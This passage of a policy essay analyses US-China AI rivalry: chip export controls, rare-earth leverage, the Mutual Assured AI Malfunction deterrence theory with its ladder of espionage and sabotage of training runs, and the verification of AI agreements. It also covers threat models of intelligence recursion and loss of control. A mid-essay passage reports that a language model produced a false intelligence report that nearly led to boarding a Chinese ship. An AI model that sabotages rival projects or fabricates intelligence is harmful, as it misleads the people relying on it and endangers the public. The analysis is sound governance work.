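| January 2026 | Considers sales of the more powerful H200 case by case | Looser |
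| May 2026 | Confirms that Chinese companies' foreign branches need licences too | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to advanced chips in other countries | Tighter |

Until January 2026 the Commerce Department's default was to refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The new policy's conditions, set out in the Federal Register, include a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold in the United States. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, pressed staff to approve sales faster. By 11 May the bureau had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number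 requested, according to congressional committee figures cited in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). McGuire had warned that H200 sales might give China as much computing power as its own factories could make in a year.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason, but Beijing had been holding back large-scale imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

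Chinese companies have other ways to reach American chips. When McGuire debated Mallaby, a Chinese developer could legally train a model entirely on an American company's cloud service, and Mallaby suggested that this gap was bigger than the controls. Washington began to close it in stages. The May guidance covers any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company operates (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The rule of 16 November requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their users. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where the risk of diversion is high, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

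The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Enforcement was slow in that case, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. On 20 November Bessent said that no further restrictions on older chips were needed. McGuire's campaign would require the US government to be much more consistent.

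### Chips in return for safety

The opposite strategy would be to offer concessions on the controls. The Cairo Review essay argues that the controls have blocked international rules on AI safety, because no such rules can work without China. It proposes direct talks on AI that could include confidence-building measures, such as fewer controls on hardware for inference, the running of models that are already trained. Chips suited only to inference would help Chinese companies serve customers more than train new frontier models. But the essay notes that reasoning models and AI agents depend on inference, so the concession would not be small.

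Trump has made a trade of this kind before. In 2018 the United States imposed a seven-year ban on American companies selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. The ban threatened to cripple ZTE, and Trump lifted it in exchange for concessions that included a $1.4 billion fine, as Just Security's *Trump’s Balancing Act with China on Frontier AI Policy* recounts. McGuire would rule out this kind of exchange.

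Few Americans in the debate want to loosen chip export controls in exchange for an agreement on AI safety. McGuire, Beall and Sheehan all reject such a trade, and the Brookings agenda for parallel safety work does not include the controls. Harding would refuse any agreement that weakens controls on advanced chips or chipmaking machines, and doubts that guardrails would restrain China unless Washington could verify and enforce them. The Chinese columnist Chen Xia told Asia Times in July 2026 that access to technology and easier export controls are what China truly cares about, but that Washington would not compromise on them.

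Other Americans favour looser controls for commercial reasons. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* weighs the advantage that controls protect against the damage they may do to American companies' position in world markets. It cites Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who called the decision to sell H200s "nuts" but also wrote that much depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive. Trading chips for safety commitments therefore has few natural supporters. People who expect superintelligence soon have the most to gain from Chinese commitments but also the most to lose from selling China chips, while people who think it is far off see less need for the commitments.

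The United States missed an opportunity to test this idea when it allowed H200 sales to China. The conditions in the licensing rule bind exporters and their customers, and the United States collected a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the country. But it did not ask the Chinese government for a commitment on AI safety. China's later reluctance to let the chips in suggested that offering H200s would not have won much in return. China might concede more for better chips or for chipmaking machines, which the United States is least willing to sell.

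A sale is also hard to undo, whereas a safety commitment has to last for years. If China broke its commitment, the United States could stop future shipments but could not take back the chips already delivered. Rented computing power would suit the United States better as an inducement, because the provider can switch it off. Mallaby doubted that a cloud company would know which accounts to cut off, but the November rule should make that easier by requiring data centres to identify their users. Beijing would dislike renting because its access could be cut off. Harding cites a report that a deal for Boeing aircraft was falling apart in July because China did not want to depend on American support that Washington could later restrict.

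### Why the leading side would accept limits

If maximum pressure worked and China asked for an agreement, Washington would have less reason to want one. The table uses the payoffs from the race example in the first section to compare an even race with one in which a long lead gives the United States a 90% chance of winning.

| Risk of catastrophe | Each state, even race | United States, long lead | China, far behind | Each state, joint restraint |
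|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −2 | 5.8 | −9.8 | 4 |
| 10% | −10 | −2.8 | −17.2 | 4 |

In an even race, both states would prefer an enforceable agreement at either level of risk. With a long American lead, China wants an agreement much more, as McGuire predicts. But at a 2% risk, the United States expects a payoff of 5.8 from racing and only 4 from restraint. The United States would prefer the agreement only if it put the risk above about 3.7%. The plan therefore depends on American leaders taking the danger seriously, but the president who would have to carry it out has called such fears a hoax.

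Washington could still get a deal it prefers to racing by demanding unequal terms. An agreement worth 7 to the United States and 1 to China would leave both better off than a race at 2%. In practice, such terms would mean light limits on American developers and heavy ones on Chinese developers. Chinese strategists say that arms control exists to impose this kind of unequal limit.

McGuire's view of the lead makes it harder to see when the United States would stop trying to extend it. In the debate with Mallaby, McGuire said that the country's enduring policy should be to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", and that a larger lead is always better. On that view, the United States should still aim for a thirty-month lead once it had one of twenty-four months.

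Supporters can reply that a state far ahead has time to be careful, like the leader that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model. McGuire also has a fairly modest agreement in mind. During the Cold War the United States developed locks that kept nuclear weapons from going off without a code, and McGuire says it quietly cooperated with Moscow on them because neither country wanted thieves or rogue officers to be able to use a bomb. A similar agreement on AI would require little sacrifice from the leader and might keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but it would not slow a race to superintelligence.

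### Concessions or self-sufficiency

Economic pressure works only under certain conditions. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a student essay and runner-up for the Jimmy Carter Prize, takes these conditions from a framework by William Norris of Texas A&M University. The state applying the pressure must need the trade less than its target does, and the target must be unable to buy the same goods elsewhere. The demand must also be small enough for the target to accept, because no amount of economic pain will make a state give up an interest it considers existential.

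The ZTE ban met these conditions, since ZTE could not replace the American parts and could tolerate a fine. Under McGuire's plan, China would also struggle to replace American chips, at least while Huawei's output stays small. But the plan demands more than a fine. China would have to accept indefinite American superiority in a technology that both governments expect to decide economic and military power. The essay argues that earlier controls gave Beijing much the same choice, and that Beijing chose self-sufficiency.

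Beijing's treatment of the H200 is the best recent evidence for this view. Chinese companies were short of computing power and American chips were available, yet the government limited imports to protect its own industry. Huawei had earlier lost access to advanced foreign chips, which badly damaged its phone business, but it recovered with weaker chips and clever engineering, as Mallaby saw on a visit to the company. The Global Times, quoted by Asia Times, wrote in July that Washington no longer expects to knock China out and is trying to prolong its advantage for as long as possible.

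Defenders of the controls answer that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. It had made self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing a national goal by 2020, two years before the broad chip controls. McGuire adds that phones are a poor comparison, because AI chips are larger and harder to make, so Chinese factories would have to discard more of them. Chinese companies say that a lack of computing power holds them back. The controls have probably slowed China's developers while strengthening its government's determination to do without American chips. This gives the United States an advantage for some years, but so far has not produced a concession on AI safety.

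### Rare earths

China can also apply pressure, because it controls roughly 70% of the world's supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. It restricted exports of some of them in April 2025 and greatly widened the restrictions in October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

The American rule on subsidiaries took effect on 29 September, just before China widened its restrictions on rare earth exports. In November, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each government suspended its new measure for a year. China had therefore won the suspension of a major American export restriction by threatening the supply of rare earths that American factories needed. Trump also approved H200 sales after the summit, but Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied him for months, so it is hard to say how much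 rare earths influenced that decision.

The truce has since become more fragile. Both governments formalised an extension in November 2026, but China's new pause on rare earth export curbs lasts only until 10 January 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). Short extensions let Beijing renew the threat of curbs every few weeks. McGuire's article proposes cutting China off from American technology but does not discuss rare earths, which is a serious omission. If Trump is right about why Washington hesitated over Megaspeed, Washington was already holding back measures much smaller than McGuire's for the sake of the truce.

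China's leverage has limits too. On 16 November, a week after China announced its extension, Washington issued the rule on remote access, and Xi still met Trump three days later. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that later that month China extended a separate pause on restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. Beijing evidently wanted the truce enough to tolerate one more chip rule, but a campaign to close every loophole at once would test that tolerance much more.

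### Desperation on the weaker side

McGuire wants Beijing to see American AI as a profound threat to its security, but a government that believes this has options besides negotiating. The Cairo Review essay warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes those companies' most advanced chips. Tighter controls could make such action more likely, because China would have less to lose from a crisis that stopped production of chips it mostly cannot buy.

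In the race example with a 2% risk, China expects a payoff of −2 from an even race, so it would not start a confrontation that it expected to end at −5, even if that were certain to stop the race. When China is far behind, it expects −9.8 from racing, and the same confrontation becomes attractive. An agreement worth 4 would be better still, but China can choose it only if Washington offers it. The most dangerous period would be the year or more when the gap was widening and the United States was not yet ready to offer terms.

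McGuire thinks a narrow gap is more dangerous, because China could then use its own AI for cyberattacks and military operations against the United States. The controls have also been in force for four years without provoking an attack on Taiwan, though the American lead in that time has been only a few months, and China might react differently to a lead of two years. A war over Taiwan would do China enormous harm whatever happened to the chip supply. China would lose less by sabotaging the American AI projects that frightened it.

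## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

If the United States and China could each sabotage the other's AI projects, the threat might deter both from racing openly for superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

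### Why each side would hold back

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state is in danger whenever a rival approaches superintelligence. Everyone might die if the rival loses control of the AI, and if it keeps control, it could develop weapons that overwhelm other states or disarm their nuclear forces. They conclude that any great power would disable a rival's project before either could happen, and that no government would openly try for dominance because all of them can foresee this response. They think this deterrence already exists between the leading AI powers, and that it requires governments to recognise their situation but not to sign a treaty. They deny that they are advocating attacks.

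The main worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research without people. The paper gives the example of an AI that does world-class research 100 times as fast as a person, running as 10,000 copies. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A state a few months behind could soon be too far behind to catch up, so it would have reason to act early.

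The paper arranges the possible attacks as a ladder. The last column below adds what the target would probably notice.

| Step | What the attacking state does | What the target would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads developers' messages and learns what they are building | Nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Degrades a training run or makes chips fail more often | Poor results that look like bugs |
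| Overt cyberattack | Disrupts cooling or power, or deletes code | An attack, perhaps without proof of who did it |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or power plants | An act of war |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | A war, or the approach of one |

Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks are probably unnecessary and that defence is impractical for now. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

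To keep the standoff from turning into a war, each government would make clear in advance how it would respond to specific actions. Both would build data centres far from cities, keep AI chips away from rogue states and extremists, and develop cyberattacks good enough to make missiles unnecessary. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres. The precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other's missiles.

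### From threats to inspection

MAIM could lead to an agreement if a government wants to protect its harmless data centres. A rival that cannot tell whether a data centre is running a consumer chatbot or being used to build superintelligence might attack it either way, so the owner has reason to let inspectors in. Inspections would replace some of the spying, and jointly controlled off-switches would replace some of the sabotage. Once relations had improved, the two countries might agree to use AI to develop better AI, slowly and under international supervision, and to divide the benefits.

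Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They expect wary rivals to reject a voluntary halt unless those rivals can detect and stop violations. They also think governments will not hurry to build inspection systems without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage would give them.

In the race example, the threat of sabotage could solve a problem with McGuire's "maximum pressure" plan. Under that plan, at a 2% risk of catastrophe, a United States with a long lead would do better by racing (5.8) than under joint restraint (4). If Chinese sabotage had more than about a 31% chance of stopping the American project and leaving both states with 0, the United States would do better under joint restraint.

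The threat of sabotage works as a deterrent only if China also offers to hold back. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. This is true if the rival keeps racing, but not if both states stop, because joint restraint is worth more to each than a ruined project. Proponents of the theory tend to leave the offer of restraint until later.

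### Three claims and two conclusions

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. For simplicity, the United States is the leader here and China the saboteur.

| Claim | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it | Delaney's confidence |
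|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States has superintelligence | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research | Some Chinese nuclear weapons would probably survive any attempt to disarm China | About 70% |
| China will attack American AI projects to prevent this | China could not trust American promises about how it would use such power | China would fear retaliation | About 60% |
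| The United States will back down | Most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | It might protect its projects, or think China was bluffing | About 60% |

If all three hold, the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. Delaney calls this conclusion descriptive. The other conclusion, about what people should want, is that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage.

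Multiplying the three figures gives about 25% for the descriptive conclusion. But Delaney counts the second claim as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months. A threat so convincing that China never had to carry it out would not count, though this is the outcome supporters of MAIM most want. The 25% is therefore closer to an estimate of the chance that sabotage succeeds than of the chance that deterrence does.

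The second conclusion depends on values as well as facts. Someone who thinks nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept even some missile strikes to secure that pause. Someone more worried about nuclear war, or about sharing the future with the Chinese Communist Party, might prefer the United States to race to build superintelligence.

### Chinese fear of American superintelligence

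The best recent evidence for the first claim appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the journal warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop unintended goals and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. At least some people close to the party's leaders therefore have in mind the same danger as Hendrycks and colleagues, who fear that a recursion could lead to an intelligence explosion.

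The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Two months earlier, The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argued that Beijing worried more about people using AI to tear society apart than about rogue agents. Chinese developers also talk openly about building self-improving AI. Zhipu has said it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which suggests it does not expect a rival to sabotage such projects.

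Some experts doubt that even superintelligence would disempower a nuclear-armed state. In a paper for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Delaney adds that a state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable every launcher might leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. But Beijing would be acting on its own estimate of the danger, so it might still panic.

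American behaviour in 2026 gives little support to the claim that the US government expects Chinese superintelligence to end its power. That year it approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, which it would hardly have done if it expected this.

### Seeing what the rival is building

China would also need to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither country can watch the other well enough. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter as much and are much harder to detect. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less computing power than they expected. Progress may also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and they would have to watch many laboratories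 at once, some spread over several sites.

Arnold writes that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that it is trying to build superintelligence, or might miss a new type of model until it was too late to respond. A state that fears finding out too late will attack on weak evidence, and a rival that knows this has reason to attack even sooner. Spying could make matters worse, since agents who can see how close a project is to success can often steal its work too.

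Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency proposals would help. The first claim is true but incomplete. In a race without MAIM, a government that overestimates its rival will probably spend more and take fewer precautions. If it has also prepared cyberattacks and told its rival to expect them, the same mistake could lead to an attack.

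The United States made a mistake of this kind in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated in the American military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, as Lillis and Cohen revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce it, according to Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026). American forces came close to boarding the ship, as The Straits Times reports in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The purpose of a training run is much harder to check than a ship's cargo.

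### Red lines

Even a government with excellent spies would have to decide what it would not tolerate. MIRI's April 2025 essay *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, sets out seven conditions for deterrence. The target must be unable to take the unwanted step without crossing a red line. The state making the threat must be able to explain the line clearly and see when the target crosses it, and it must be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened loss must outweigh what the target hopes to gain, and the target's leaders must respond to losses and gains.

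Abecassis finds the conditions on red lines the hardest to meet. A fleet of AI systems doing all their own research is an obvious line, but by the time a laboratory has one, a rival may have only days or weeks to respond. An earlier line is harder to draw because training a model to write ordinary software also makes it better at AI research. A developer could also hand over research to AI gradually, without ever doing anything that clearly justified an attack.

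Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about speed by citing projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, though nobody knows how long it would take. They also argue that a vague red line can deter, as American threats to respond to cyberattacks do. No rival has taken down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response.

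The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks. Everyone would notice a national blackout, so Washington could decide afterwards whether the attack had gone too far, but a laboratory can automate its research in private. A vague red line is also a poor basis for an agreement, because inspectors need to know what to look for.

The gradual approach that Abecassis feared is already visible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that an intelligence explosion may be in its early stages, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. Neither government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage the other's projects or named a point at which it would do so.

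MIRI's essay also argues that the step from threats to inspections is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to make a threat but needs a threat to get the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage, which they think is easy because most laboratories have poor security, and add inspections as the standoff matures. This is a reasonable answer, but the first threats would rest on the least reliable information, so the most dangerous period would come before inspectors arrived.

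### The risk of war

Rehman and colleagues call threats to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is self-defence against a rival's aggressive bid for dominance. They expect international norms to change as officials grasp the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may well change, but mutual assured destruction became accepted after the world had seen what nuclear weapons could do. If American AI projects were sabotaged before any comparable demonstration of what AI can do, the US government would probably see the sabotage as an assault on American companies.

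*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that seems harmless, but that either might do so if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash treat the danger as depending on several variables rather than assuming that a race leads to war.

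As in other confrontations, a state that is far behind has more reason to risk sabotage. Suppose, in the race example, that sabotage has a 50% chance of ending the race with 0 for both states, but might also start a war in which each would lose 100. At a 2% risk of catastrophe, a state in an even race should accept up to about a 1% chance of war, and a state far behind up to about 5%. Hendrycks and Khoja expect similar desperation from Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

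In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. The United States decided against it, even though China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. China could do so today, which makes an American attack on its AI programme even harder to imagine, though an intelligence explosion would also be more frightening than a first Chinese bomb.

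Several researchers would prefer to reduce states' fear of a rival's breakthrough than to organise threats of sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the United States resilient enough to withstand such a breakthrough. A state has less reason to attack the leader if it is confident it can survive coming second.

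*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to dominate them. One option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American models should behave. Delaney raises a similar idea but doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit on itself, and once it had superintelligence, nobody could hold it to the promise.

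### Whether sabotage could stop a project

Abecassis thinks sabotage would delay a project but not stop it. Developers watch a training run closely and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players sabotage each other constantly and both keep building.

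If sabotage can't stop a project, a state might threaten to attack other targets, such as a rival's power grid. MIRI's essay distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. Punishment is usually more likely to escalate, and no ordinary punishment would outweigh the benefit of world domination.

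Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. It could make the riskiest methods less attractive and force a determined rival to spend heavily on protection, which would also reveal the rival's intentions. This is a good defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but only a partly successful one of sabotage as a route to agreement. In the race example, delays that erased a long American lead would make the United States want a deal, but at a 2% risk each side would still gain by cheating on it.

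Covert sabotage also has two incompatible purposes in the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues favor it because a failed training run looks like bad luck, so it causes little diplomatic trouble. But Hendrycks and Khoja want early attacks to warn the rival that it has crossed a line. An engineer who mistakes an attack for a software bug learns nothing about China's red lines. Making the attack obvious enough to serve as a warning would also put pressure on the victim to respond. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an earlier critique by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that the difficulty of identifying an attacker would weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that an anonymous attack can still ruin a project, but the victim can't negotiate with an attacker it can't identify.

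Progress that comes from better algorithms is harder to sabotage, because destroying a data centre does not erase knowledge of the algorithms. Hendrycks and Khoja do not address this directly. They could fairly reply that thousands of AI systems doing research need a lot of chips, whatever algorithm they use, but this reply gets weaker as algorithms become more efficient.

Developers could also spread a training run across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and that protecting them would take time and money away from the race. This reply is convincing for now. The original paper suggests inspections by AI systems once development needs fewer chips in one place. Arnold objects that such inspectors do not exist yet and might come too late.

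Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became secure against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain. A missile fired from China at an American data centre could easily look like the start of a nuclear war.

MAIM therefore depends on both countries leaving their laboratories somewhat exposed. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends enough security to stop well-financed terrorists but not the most determined efforts of the strongest states. American experts seem to favor less exposure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a declared policy of responding to the theft or sabotage of American AI with measures such as economic sanctions, and calls the lack of a clear posture a significant gap. Such a policy would deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on, and it makes Delaney's third claim, that the United States would back down, harder to believe.

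### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's country in return | To disable a project before it succeeds |
| What triggers the threat | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a project has become too dangerous |
| How visible the violation is | Satellites and radar can detect missile launches within minutes | Spies see parts of what happens inside a laboratory |
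| Time to respond | About half an hour for a long-range missile | Days or weeks according to some critics, months or years according to defenders |
| What happens if the state waits | It can still retaliate, for example from submarines | It may lose the power to respond |

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a government would probably have more time to respond than it would in a missile attack, but it would be much less certain about what was happening. The most important difference is that submarines allow a nuclear power to wait for proof that an attack is real, while a state that waits for proof of superintelligence may act too late, so it is under pressure to act on a guess.

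*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* compares a nuclear standoff with the AI race mathematically. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of attacking, π is the chance of disarming the enemy completely, and D is the damage from retaliation. If I is 10, π is one half and D is 100, the prize must be worth more than 120. If D doubles to 200, the threshold rises to 220, so more destructive weapons make an attack less attractive. In the paper's model of the AI race, D cancels out and so does not discourage an attack, because nobody can threaten a second strike and waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely.

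Sabotage would restore a penalty for racing, but the penalty would be the loss of an AI project rather than the destruction of a country. Hendrycks and Khoja find comparisons with MAD unhelpful because MAIM works by prevention, not retaliation. If that is right, they cannot use the long nuclear peace as evidence that MAIM would be stable.

### From deterrence to agreement in practice

Mutual vulnerability helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach the 1972 treaty, which is the best precedent for moving from threats to negotiated limits. But deterrence can also last for decades without producing an agreement, as it has between the United States and China, which have never signed a treaty limiting the size of either country's nuclear arsenal. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty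 limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that nuclear powers are investing in deterrence instead of cooperation.

Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Perry World House reports that American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to give up the programme through negotiations have not succeeded so far. The attackers were far stronger than Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to threaten them with. Neither the United States nor China would have that advantage over the other.

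An earlier period of the Iranian case is more encouraging. In 2015, some years after Stuxnet and under heavy sanctions, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and international inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement three years later, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

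## Verification as the condition for agreement

No inspectors today could tell Washington or Beijing whether the other was keeping an agreement on AI, in the way that inspectors could for Iran's nuclear programme. Supporters of verification, the methods one party uses to check that another is keeping an agreement, think this gap is the main reason the United States and China have not agreed on limits. If engineers built reliable checks, each government could expect to catch cheating in time to respond, so neither would have to trust the other to accept limits. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, argues that whether agreements on AI are politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify them.

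American officials often treat distrust as the obstacle. In a 2025 interview, Vice President JD Vance raised the same worry as Bessent, that China might not join a pause (quoted in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026).

### "Talk, but don't sign anything"

*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, a week before the Beijing summit of May 2026, supports talks, voluntary norms and a crisis hotline but opposes signing any enforceable limit. It argues that a limit restrains only the party that honours it, and offers two historical warnings.

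In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934, leaving the others with navies planned around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

Japan left the naval treaty openly, giving the required two years' notice, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Better detection would not have prevented this. The United States was also to blame for its own weakness, because it had not built all the ships the treaties allowed. Two years' notice gives a rival some time to start building battleships, but a country that resumed AI training could pull far ahead within months. An AI agreement would therefore need a plan for what each side does if the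 other withdraws, however good the inspectors are.

The Biological Weapons Convention is better evidence for verification than against it, because it included no inspections. Western governments suspected a violation after an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Moscow admitted to a biological weapons programme only in 1992. The convention was also not what led the United States to give up biological weapons, since President Nixon had already renounced them in 1969.

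The R Street Institute has good reason to compare AI with biology, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory, and a data centre training a forbidden model can look like one serving customers. The institute argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, but inspectors can count the many thousands of specialised chips that frontier training currently needs and measure the large amount of electricity it uses. Tonnage was an imperfect measure too, since Japan built cruisers heavier than it declared.

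A more encouraging precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, a missile that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz caution that no comparable measurement can show whether an AI model will cause harm. The lack of such a measurement is a serious problem for a rule against dangerous models, but a smaller one for a rule about how much compute a developer uses.

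### How likely detection has to be

The race example gives a rough idea of how reliable verification must be. At a 2% risk of catastrophe, each state gets 4 if both keep the agreement. A state that cheats undetected gets 7.8. If the other state detects the cheating in time, it starts racing too, and both get −2. If q is the chance of timely detection, cheating has an expected value of 7.8(1 − q) − 2q, or 7.8 − 9.8q. Cheating is therefore worse than keeping the agreement when q is above about 39%.

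The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on how dangerous the states think the race is. It is 60% if they see no risk of catastrophe, about 17% if they put the risk at 4%, and zero if they put it above about 5.5%, because a state would then no longer gain by racing alone. Penalties also reduce the chance needed. If sanctions lowered a caught cheater's payoff from −2 to −7, a 26% chance of detection would be enough.

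Detection also protects a state that intends to keep its word. At a 2% risk, a state that cannot detect cheating should sign only if it thinks its rival is less than about 38% likely to cheat, because undetected cheating leaves it with a payoff of −11.8. With a 90% chance of timely detection, it could sign even if it thought its rival was 86% likely to cheat. The best argument for verification is that it lets governments make agreements with rivals they deeply distrust.

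The calculation leaves out several things that matter:

- **A long lead.** The United States would expect 5.8 from an open race if it had the long lead described in the section on chip controls. Being caught would only return it to that race, so at a 2% risk no chance of detection would deter it.
- **False alarms.** If an honest state runs a 10% risk that a false alarm will end the agreement, keeping it is worth 3.4 instead of 4, and the threshold rises to about 45%.
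- **Repeated checks.** A 10% chance of detection each month adds up to 41% over five months, provided each check is independent. A cheat who has found a flaw in the equipment can pass every check.
- **The cost of checking.** Inspections take money and may expose secrets, which makes the agreement worth less to both sides.

Timely detection can also become harder as a pause continues. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in which both countries keep installing chips. With more chips, the country that is behind would need less time to reach the leader's level if it secretly resumed development, so the leader would have less time to detect the violation and respond. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, but fewer than six if it resumed after two years.

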